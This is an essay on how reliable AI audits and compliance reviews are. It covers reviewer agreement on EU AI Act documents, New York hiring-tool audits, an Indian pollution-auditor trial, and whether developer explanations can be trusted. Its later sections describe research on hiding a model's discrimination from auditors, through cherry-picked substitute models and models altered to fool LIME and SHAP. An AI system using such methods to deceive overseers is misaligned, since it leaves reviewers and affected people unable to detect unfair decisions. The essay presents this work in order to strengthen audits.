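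One of the Article 10 excerpts, about representativeness, describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, an invented system that predicts road hazards. Suburban and low-income areas contained about 35% of the road network but supplied fewer than 12% of the system's 3.2 million incident reports. The system's risk scores for incidents in those areas were on average 17% lower. The developer had given some of the data extra weight, which only partly fixed the problem, and put warnings in the user guidance.

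The reviewers gave this excerpt similar scores of 2, 3 and 3. All three noticed that the data under-represented some areas and found the remedies lacking, but their written reasons suggest that they differed over what followed from this. The first reviewer would not give a 1 because Article 10 has "few brightline requirements", which made the minimum standard unclear. The second objected that the document did not describe the effects of the remedies. The third concluded that the system "does not fully comply" but still gave it a "moderate probability" of compliance.

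The third reviewer's answer shows a problem with the scale. A reviewer who is sure that a system breaches the Act should give it a very low probability of compliance, even if the breach is minor. The third reviewer seems to have used the score to rate how close the system came to complying. Two people could both give a 3, one because the system half complies and the other because the document is too vague to judge. Alpha would treat the two scores as perfect agreement, although the first person would presumably want better data and the second would want better documentation.

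### Agreement in other reviews

Simpler questions do not always produce higher agreement. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclosed, including details of their training data. Two researchers independently scored each developer and agreed on about 85% of the 1,000 answers. The average final score was 37 out of 100. If both researchers answered "yes" about that often, they would agree 53% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.68. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from AIReg-Bench, but it is lower than one might expect for questions about whether a company has published something. Reviewers still have to decide how much detail counts as disclosure.

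Untrained reviewers can do much worse. PROBAST is a checklist for judging whether a study of a medical prediction model is likely to be biased. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* (Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues, 2023), six people applied it to 42 studies. They rated the first 20 with only the published guidance, and the other 22 after training that included specific decision rules. On Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, they scored between 0.07 and 0.54 before the training, depending on the part of the checklist, and between 0.29 and 0.78 afterwards. The second batch may have been easier to rate, but agreement on the overall verdict rose by about 0.4, which is probably too much to be luck.

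Some of the most relevant evidence on AI documentation is hard to interpret because it lacks such figures. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards (short documents in which developers describe their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that evaluates language models. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the worst ratings, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

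The study gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims. The interval accounts for which claims happened to be sampled, but not for differences between raters. About 42% of the claims fell in the middle category. If a slightly more generous second rater moved one in ten of these up, the well-supported share would rise to 42.3%, almost the top of the interval. Mahule's broad finding that most claims lack good support would still hold, but the exact percentages might change.

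### What makes reviewers agree more often

The PROBAST experiment suggests that training helps most when it includes decision rules specific to the material being scored. The AIReg-Bench session taught reviewers about the Act and its articles, which may not have been enough to bring the harsh and lenient reviewers' scores closer. All six could instead have scored the same ten practice excerpts, compared their scores and agreed on what a 2 or a 4 looks like. The researchers could then have measured how harsh or lenient each reviewer still was before the real scoring began.

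Reviewers should also score separately before they confer. Otherwise a confident colleague may persuade the others, and their agreement will not show that they reached the same scores independently. They can still discuss their scores afterwards to catch oversights, as long as the published agreement figure comes from the original scores. For the Transparency Index, the two researchers scored separately and then settled their disagreements.

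Written reasons let others see why scores differ. In the SafeRoute case, they showed that the reviewers had read the same facts and drawn different conclusions. If one reviewer had instead missed the 12% figure, the remedy would have been more careful reading, not a new rule. Marino and colleagues also asked reviewers to mark excerpts that were hard to score, but the reviewers seldom did. Reviewers' sense of difficulty may therefore be a poor guide to where they will disagree.

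Using several reviewers per document makes the combined verdict more stable without making any individual more consistent. A standard formula for the reliability of the average score from *k* reviewers is *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α). For three reviewers and an alpha of 0.651, this gives about 0.85, so the average scores of two such panels would agree fairly well. The formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, which would be false if, for example, they had all learned the same mistaken reading of the Act in training. Three reviewers also cost about three times as much as one.

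The remaining method is to narrow the criterion. For SafeRoute, the three reviewers could have checked whether each area's share of incident reports was between 0.8 and 1.25 times its share of the road network. For the suburban and low-income areas the ratio is at most 12 / 35 = 0.34, so all three reviewers, and almost any others, would have failed the system.

### Whether narrow criteria miss the point

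Critics could object, with some justification, that such rules produce agreement by asking an easier and less important question. The road network may be the wrong basis for comparison, because city centres have more traffic per kilometre of road. If the suburban and low-income areas accounted for only 15% of actual accidents, a 12% share of the reports would give a ratio of 0.8 and the system would pass. Reviewers would agree perfectly under either rule, but the two rules would lead to opposite verdicts.

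A developer could also meet the rule without helping the people it is supposed to protect. SafeRoute had at most 384,000 reports from the under-represented areas. If its developer deleted about 1.8 million reports from the city centre, those 384,000 would make up 28% of the remaining data, and 28 / 35 = 0.8. The system would then pass without any new reports from the suburbs. Meta's coverage targets allowed similar levelling down.

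But a vague criterion doesn't solve these problems. The six reviewers had the full wording of Article 10 and could consider everything relevant, yet it was one of the two articles on which they disagreed most. Under a vague rule, each reviewer still has to choose between roads and accidents, but does so privately, and the developer learns which choice applied only when the verdict arrives, if at all.

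Several narrow criteria are harder to game than one. SafeRoute's developer might have to meet the ratio, hold a minimum number of reports from each area, and show that predicted risk is within 5% of actual risk everywhere. Deleting data from the city centre would satisfy the first criterion, but it wouldn't help with the second and might not help with the third. Reviewers could give a separate opinion on whether the criteria cover what matters for this system. They would probably disagree more about that than about the arithmetic, but readers could see exactly where they disagreed.

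Someone still has to choose the criteria, and developers who write their own may pick criteria their data already meet. This is a good reason to want the European data standard, because a standards body can debate the criteria for roads and accidents once, before anyone knows which products will pass. But if it chose badly, every reviewer would repeat its mistake.

### Agreement about a document that is false

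None of these methods makes a document true. The AIReg-Bench reviewers gave the top score 111 times, always to excerpts about systems that didn't exist. The researchers had told the language model to invent evidence where necessary and not to disclose that it was fictional. The reviewers were not necessarily fooled, because their task was to judge whether each excerpt *depicted* compliance. They also scored the excerpts for plausibility, and the median was 4 out of 5. A real developer could hand over an equally convincing document about tests it never ran.

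Suppose SafeRoute were real and its developer had written that 35% of the incident reports came from suburban and low-income areas, when the true figure was 12%. Three careful reviewers might all give the document a 5, and reading more closely would not help, because they could not detect the error from the document alone.

A modest amount of primary evidence would reveal more about whether the document is true than any number of extra readers. A reviewer with access to the data could draw 100 reports at random and look up where each incident happened. About 35 should come from the under-represented areas if the document is right, and about 12 if the true share is 12%. With a cut-off of 23, chance would lead the reviewer to the wrong conclusion less than 1% of the time in either case. One person could do this in a day or so, but would have to draw the sample from the complete data.

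Reviewers can also agree because they share a bias. Marino and colleagues had ten language models, most of them released in 2025, score the same excerpts. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92, but each scored 42.5% of the excerpts higher than the median human reviewer did and no more than 5% lower. The human median may be wrong, especially given how much the humans disagreed. Even so, if a company used one of these models to check the other's verdict, their agreement would mostly reflect shared leniency.

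People who use a system every day can have the same difficulty as people who read about it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) studied Lita, a companion chatbot they had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita was supposed to build its memories by merging each new observation with similar earlier ones. In two of its three memory layers, this step never ran because the software compared entries by splitting them at spaces, and the Japanese entries had none.

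The users rated Lita's memory of past conversations above the midpoint of the scale, reasonably, since that layer worked. They rated its understanding of their interests at about the midpoint, although the layer behind it had discarded 73.6% of its observations. They were more sceptical of other claims, and only one of the nine agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations. With so few users, this is weak evidence about how often people are misled, but it does show that a developer can be unaware of such a fault. One of the researchers had checked the chatbot's description of itself against its stored memories, but found out only four months later, from the program and its complete logs, that the merging had never happened.

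## Who chooses and pays the reviewer: New York hiring audits and a trial in Gujarat

A reviewer with good evidence may still have a reason to misreport it. The organisation under review usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports problems risks losing the client. New York City adopted this arrangement in a law on hiring software that took effect in July 2023. Researchers have since studied the audits, but they could not measure how many were wrong. Researchers could measure this in a trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, because a second team repeated the readings at the same factories.

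### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools". These tools use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. Software that ranks CVs might qualify, but a spam filter or a spreadsheet does not.

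An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law places these duties on the employer, even though most employers lease their tools from a vendor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

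The audit has to report an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 40 / 50 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The ratio alone can neither prove nor rule out illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

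Many tools give candidates a score and leave the employer to decide how high is high enough. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The result can differ greatly from what happens in practice, as an invented example shows:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
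| Scored above the median | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Scored in the top 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |

An employer that interviews only the top 20 could truthfully publish the ratio of 0.92.

Auditors should normally use historical data, meaning records from actual use of the tool. The Rules of the City of New York let an employer rely on other employers' records if that employer has contributed its own or has never used the tool. According to DCWP's *AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, an auditor may use test data instead if there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the published summary must explain why. The law firm Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023) reports that the city set no requirements for test data and no threshold for statistical significance, leaving both to the auditor.

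DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) bars auditors from working for the employer or the vendor, or having a financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since employers have to hire their auditors and, as Cooley notes, vendors may commission audits of their own tools. The rule therefore excludes employees and shareholders, but auditors still depend on the client, who selects and pays them, supplies much of the data and publishes the results.

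### Why a missing audit did not prove a violation

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers had published audits a few months after the law took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors.

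| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. A publication rate of 5% is still very low given how common hiring software is, but the study could not establish that any employer had broken the law.

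The main obstacle was the city's definition of "substantially assist". A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The same tool can therefore require an audit at one employer but not at another. An employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can't see how the employer weighs the two. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

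An employer might also use no such tool, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the audit where the students didn't find it. Or it might have broken the law by commissioning an audit and keeping it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. In practice, no outsider can refute an employer's claim that the law does not apply to it.

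The published audits were probably not typical. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, had ratios below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Selective publication can produce this gap. Suppose 50 of 100 audited tools have a low ratio, and employers publish only two of those 50 audits but 40 of the other 50. About 95% of the published audits will then show no low ratio.

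Employers had a clear reason to be selective. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fines. The city also relied on complaints to find violations, and job seekers rarely know whether a tool is covered. When the study came out, the researchers knew of no complaints.

### What the published audits contained

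Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. There was no central register, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the nine low ratios out of 386, because one audit can report 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their combinations, and a few low ratios may be spread over many audits. Some low ratios may also be due to chance. If a tool treats everyone alike and selects half of all applicants, a group of 30 people has about a one in ten chance of a ratio below 0.8 when compared with a large group.

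The audits often departed from the formula. No ratio can exceed 1 if the most selected group is the basis for comparison, yet 54% of audits had at least one that did. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mainly to different views about which groups may serve as the basis. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and an invented example shows how much can depend on that choice:

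| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio if the smallest group counts | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 250 | 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Black | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 12 | 9 | 75% | 1.00 | Not reported |

Two auditors could follow the rules with the same records, yet one could report 0.60 for Black applicants and the other 0.90. An auditor has good reasons to leave out a group of 12, since three fewer selections would cut its selection rate from 75% to 50%. But the rules let the auditor decide, and the auditor could do so after seeing which version the client would prefer.

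Missing data cause even more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could affect each group's selection rate. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

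Suppose a hiring tool selected 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, and the employer doesn't know the sex of another 50 applicants. The reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. With the men's rate held at 50%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.72, if all 50 are women the tool rejected, to 1.12, if all 50 are women it selected.

With this method, which makes a deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same make-up as the others. The researchers recommend that auditors report how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which could narrow the range. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 in the example, the range would shrink to between 0.80 and 1.02.

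About 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group, so with enough invented applicants the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the tool does. The ratios are therefore no evidence about the tool, even if the calculation is reproducible. In another audit using test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

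Historical data could be uninformative too. Several employers published reports with many identical figures, apparently because the auditor had pooled records from users of the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the report. Some reports also contained simple mistakes, such as a selection rate that did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. No rule required a second person to check for such errors.

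Some auditors still drew confident conclusions. One declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. When they published in June 2025, they were not aware of any enforcement action under the law. They recommended that employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, which would make a missing audit much easier to notice.

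### What auditors said about their work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people in or around the new audit market. Many sold audits or related services, so they had an interest in calling for more auditing, but they were also candid about how easily an auditor could abuse the system. One said the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

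Auditors often had difficulty getting the data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records and the software. Auditors said that some vendors wanted to protect trade secrets, and that confidentiality agreements kept them from seeing relevant records. One said a firm had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what it needed. An auditor who depends on the client for future work may be less willing to insist.

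Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* explains that employers may not infer the missing information, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that people did so anyway, often from applicants' names. One client without gender data assumed that half its applicants were women. That assumption doesn't identify which applicants were women, so it can't show whether the tool favoured men.

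The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to fix problems, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. A few thought anyone who advises a client should not also judge the result, while others thought working closely with clients improved audits. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor.

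Methods also differed because the law left room for interpretation. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that it doesn't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes practising auditors who derived their own criteria from the law's text and their experience of testing algorithms. Other auditors could reasonably derive different ones. A low-quality audit in New York could therefore result from a wish to please the client, lack of access or an honest choice of method, and the published reports rarely show which.

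### How the Gujarat trial worked

Gujarat's pollution audits had the same basic structure. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and water, and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence.

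Hardly anyone trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

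The new system had four parts:

- Random assignment. The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant could not replace the auditor.
- Payment from a central pool. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit, whatever they reported.
- Repeat measurements. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. They checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
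- Incentive pay, in the second year only. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

A 20% check is a stronger deterrent the more reports an auditor falsifies. If an auditor falsifies reports on ten plants and each has an independent one in five chance of a repeat visit, the chance of at least one repeat visit is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

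Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. This let the researchers estimate the amount of misreporting under the old system. Emissions vary from day to day, so a difference between two readings at one plant is weak evidence of misreporting. But if auditors are honest, these differences should largely cancel out across many plants.

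### Effects on false reports and emissions

They did not cancel out. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. The repeat measurements put 59% of plants above it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously concentrated just below the limit:

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
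|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings within the limit in audits over repeat measurements, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The last row is the most useful measure of false reporting. The new system reduced the excess by about 80%, but particle readings still clustered just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors continued to invent figures.

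In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the result can't be explained by the new system attracting better auditors. The firms evidently knew how to audit accurately and did so more often when the incentives changed.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme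 readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. Honest audits changed what factories did because the regulator acted on the results. It issued a closure warning or had a plant's utilities cut off in more than 70% of cases where it had found pollution above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

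The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most, since every plant in the new system got all four. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when incentive pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but this compares one year with another rather than randomly chosen groups. Auditors working under the old system also seemed to report more accurately after a repeat visit to one of their plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because auditors would just pocket a higher fee if no one checked their work, and checks alone would leave them with a reason to cultivate a reputation for leniency.

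### How far the result carries over to AI

Clients choose and pay their auditors for New York's hiring audits, the same arrangement that led auditors to misreport in Gujarat. Meta likewise proposed and paid Guidehouse, although the Justice Department had to agree. Nobody has checked AI auditors' work by repeating their measurements, so we don't know whether they misreport as often as Gujarat's auditors did, and some AI audit firms may have more of a reputation to lose. But the trial is a strong reason not to assume that their reports are accurate.

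The Gujarat trial also casts doubt on accreditation, a popular remedy. Groves and colleagues recommend professional standards and closer oversight of AI auditors, and they count the lack of accredited auditors as a weakness of the New York system. Gujarat's rules already provided for certified auditors, compulsory rotation and severe penalties, but its audits were still unreliable. Accreditation might well keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't stop competent ones from reporting what the client wants.

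The largest difference is that Gujarat's auditors had an agreed way to measure, which AI auditors often lack. The auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures, and each pollutant had a legal limit. If an auditor's readings were consistently lower than the colleges', the likely reason was dishonesty or carelessness. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (2025) lists uncertainty about which fairness measure is appropriate as a common obstacle to auditing. Two honest auditors could report ratios of 0.60 and 0.90 for the same applicants, and a repeat check would make one of them look dishonest.

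Incentive pay would do more harm than good in that situation. The Gujarat bonus rewarded accuracy because the colleges' readings were a good guide to the truth. If the six legal reviewers of EU AI Act documents had earned a bonus for matching a colleague's score, each would have had a reason to guess what the colleague would say. They would probably have agreed more often without judging the documents better.

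The four parts therefore have different prospects:

| Part of the Gujarat system | What it prevents | What AI audits would need |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Enough qualified auditors with no ties to the client |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Pay that depends on the verdict | A levy on clients and a body to manage it |
| Repeat measurements | Undetected false figures | An agreed measure, the original records and the same version of the tool |
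| Incentive pay | Careless or dishonest work | A repeat measurement more reliable than the audit |

Random assignment and central payment require no agreed measure, so regulators could try them even where auditors have to rely on judgement. Both would be harder to run in a small market. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms doing much the same work, whereas three auditors produced more than half of the New York reports. Auditors may also need months to understand a complex AI system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it takes time to learn a client's affairs. Auditors would also need a legal right of access, since random selection is of little use if the client can still decide what the auditor sees, as developers of the most advanced AI models often do.

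Repeat checks could work well for narrower claims. For example, New York could select one in five hiring audits at random and send a second auditor to the vendor. The second auditor would draw the applicants' records directly from the vendor's system, run the same version of the tool and calculate the ratios under written rules for handling small groups and missing data. Recalculating the ratios from the first auditor's spreadsheet would have the same limits as Guidehouse's recalculation of Meta's figures.

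A second auditor can give a hiring tool exactly the same applications and should get the same scores, provided the vendor has kept the old version and the tool adds no randomness. The colleges in Gujarat could never measure the same smoke twice, so a discrepancy between two audits of a tool would be much easier to interpret than one between two factory readings.

Accurate audits would still not guarantee fairer hiring. Gujarat's dirtiest factories risked having their power cut off, but a New York employer can comply with Local Law 144 whatever its impact ratios are. Better audits might help applicants bring discrimination cases, which would give some employers a reason to change their tools. But better audits would also give employers more reason to claim that the law doesn't apply to them, unless the city first limited their freedom to decide whether it does.

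## Experiments on whether a developer's explanation can be trusted

Even an auditor with no reason to please the client learns a great deal by asking the client's staff. A *developer explanation* is anything a developer says, writes or generates with software to account for its system. Financial auditors have a rule about how far to rely on such answers, and experiments published in 2019 showed that software-generated explanations can badly mislead a reviewer.

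### The rule about asking management

In auditing, *inquiry* means asking people for information. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, an auditor can't rely only on what staff say to conclude that a company's control (a procedure for preventing or catching errors) works. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the UK edition of the international standard, has a similar rule. It adds that inquiry may produce evidence that something is wrong, but ordinarily can't show that nothing is. This makes sense because a manager who admits a mistake has little reason to lie, whereas one who denies it may be lying or unaware of it.

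"Drift is monitored" is a claim that a control works, so a reviewer who followed the auditors' rule could not accept it on the monitoring team's word.

Both standards also rank the evidence that might corroborate an answer. Evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally better than evidence from inside the company, and what auditors obtain directly is better than what they obtain second-hand. The UK standard prefers a written record made at the time to a later spoken account. A larger quantity of poor evidence does not make up for its quality. Suppose a developer tells a reviewer that it removed only blurred photographs from its training data:

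| What the reviewer obtains next | How much it adds |
|---|---|
| The same account from a second engineer | Very little, because it is another answer from the same company |
| A description of the data written for the review | Little, for the same reason |
| A log of deletions made at the time | More, if staff could not edit it afterwards |
| The supplier's count of the photographs it delivered | More, although it shows only how many are missing |
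| The result of running the blur filter again on the original collection | Most, because the filter should remove the same photographs |

Auditors call the last of these reperformance. They also have to test whether the company's information is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure that it is. Completeness is often harder to test for training data. A developer might provide a folder of 5,000 deleted photographs, all of them blurred, but leave out 2,000 others that it also deleted.

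Some answers have little evidence to corroborate them. One example in the UK standard is what managers intend to do. Auditors may have to consider whether the managers carried out their past intentions. A developer's promise to retrain its model after an alarm is also a statement of intent. A manager's refusal to confirm something in writing also counts as evidence.

The international rules may soon become stricter. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December. According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian consultation paper on the changes, auditors would have to evaluate whether information is reliable, whereas now they only have to consider it. They would also have to avoid favouring evidence that supports the company's account.

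### Substitute models that looked fairer

Some models are too complex for anyone to follow, so developers may explain them with a *substitute model*, such as a short list of if–then rules that makes mostly the same decisions. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) tested what happens if a company can choose which substitute to show. They imagined a group of people who had complained of unfair decisions and asked for an explanation.

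They used two datasets. One held 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other held 6,167 records of offenders in Florida, from which a model predicted who would reoffend within two years. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. They then generated hundreds of substitutes for each model, kept those with at most half its gap, and picked the one that agreed with it most often:

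| | Income (gap by sex) | Reoffending (gap by race) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the model's predictions | 13 points | 17 points |
| Gap in the substitute's predictions | 5.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Cases in which the two agreed | 90.8% | 74.8% |

A reviewer who saw only the income rules would think the model less than half as unequal as it was. A high rate of agreement with the model does not prevent this error. Suppose a model approves 30 of 100 men and 17 of 100 women, a gap of 13 points. A substitute that rejects three more men and approves four more women, but otherwise makes the same decisions, has a gap of six points. It still agrees with the model on 193 of the 200 people, or 96.5%.

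Explanations that hid the gap were even easier to find for single decisions. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose neighbourhood in the data (the people with the most similar records) showed a gap of more than five points. For each woman, they found a substitute that gave the correct outcome and had no gap in that neighbourhood.

A reviewer with access to the model's actual decisions could have caught much of this. Counting those decisions would have revealed the 13-point gap, and comparing them with the Florida rules would have shown that the rules were wrong about one person in four. Aïvodji and colleagues also found that the substitute tended to agree with the model slightly less often on people whose records they had not used to build it. A reviewer who receives a list of rules should therefore test it on people the developer did not choose.

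### Misleading two common explanation tools

LIME and SHAP estimate how much each fact about a person contributed to a model's decision by altering those facts and observing how the model's output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model could make openly discriminatory decisions while these tools produced explanations that showed no discrimination.

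The researchers started with models that considered nothing except race or gender. One rated 6,172 Florida defendants by race, another rated 1,994 US communities by their share of White residents, and a third rated 1,000 German loan applicants by gender. The researchers then made altered versions that were meant to keep the same decisions but direct the tools' attention to a harmless fact. They tested these on the tenth of each dataset that they had set aside:

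| | Defendants | Communities | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME ranked the harmless fact first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Decisions unchanged in the version aimed at LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Decisions unchanged in the version aimed at SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. SHAP did somewhat better than its failure rates suggest, because misleading it also changed some of the model's decisions. In the communities data, the altered model hid its use of race in every case but changed a quarter of its decisions, so it no longer discriminated in quite the same way. When the researchers used two harmless facts instead of one, they misled SHAP in only 67% of cases for defendants and 71% for communities.

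A model altered to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP. Reviewers may therefore do better to choose their tools after the developer hands over the model. Changing the settings of a single tool is a weaker precaution, since most of the changes Slack and colleagues tried made no difference.

These experiments show that an explanation can look clean even when the system it describes discriminates in an extreme way. They don't show how often companies mislead reviewers like this. They are also several years old and used small tables of data. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack by Slack and colleagues, but it might not stop other attacks.

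When a language model explains its own decisions, the text of the explanation can change from run to run even if the decision doesn't. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, analysed runs in which two Llama models and two GPT-OSS models each had to approve or decline 50 cases and give reasons. Each model judged every case three times, with the randomness setting at zero. In each family, the decision varied in only two of the 100 combinations of model and case. The text of the reasons changed while the decision stayed the same in 38 of the Llama combinations and 22 of the GPT-OSS ones.

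The comparison counted any change in wording as a difference, so many of the new texts may have given the same reasons in other words. Still, a second reviewer who asks the model to explain its decision again may not get the explanation the developer filed. Even an identical text would not show that the stated reasons determined the decision.

### What one explanation can establish

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, argue that an outsider who sees one explanation at a time cannot establish that it is honest. They compare the developer to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them other reasons. A man who is told he can't come in because of his white shoes can check that his shoes are white. But the reason is honest only if the bouncer would turn away anyone in white shoes, and the man can't see how the bouncer treats everyone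 else.

Of all the possible yes-or-no rules that ignore protected characteristics such as race, exactly half give a yes for any one person and half give a no. A dishonest provider can therefore always find one of these rules that fits the decision it has already made, and can choose a different one for the next person.

Several explanations together can expose the lie. If two people differ only in a protected characteristic and get different decisions, no rule that ignores that characteristic can explain both decisions. Anti-discrimination campaigners test real bouncers this way, by sending people who differ only in, say, skin colour. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that at least one such pair always exists for a model that uses a protected characteristic. However, finding one may take many attempts.

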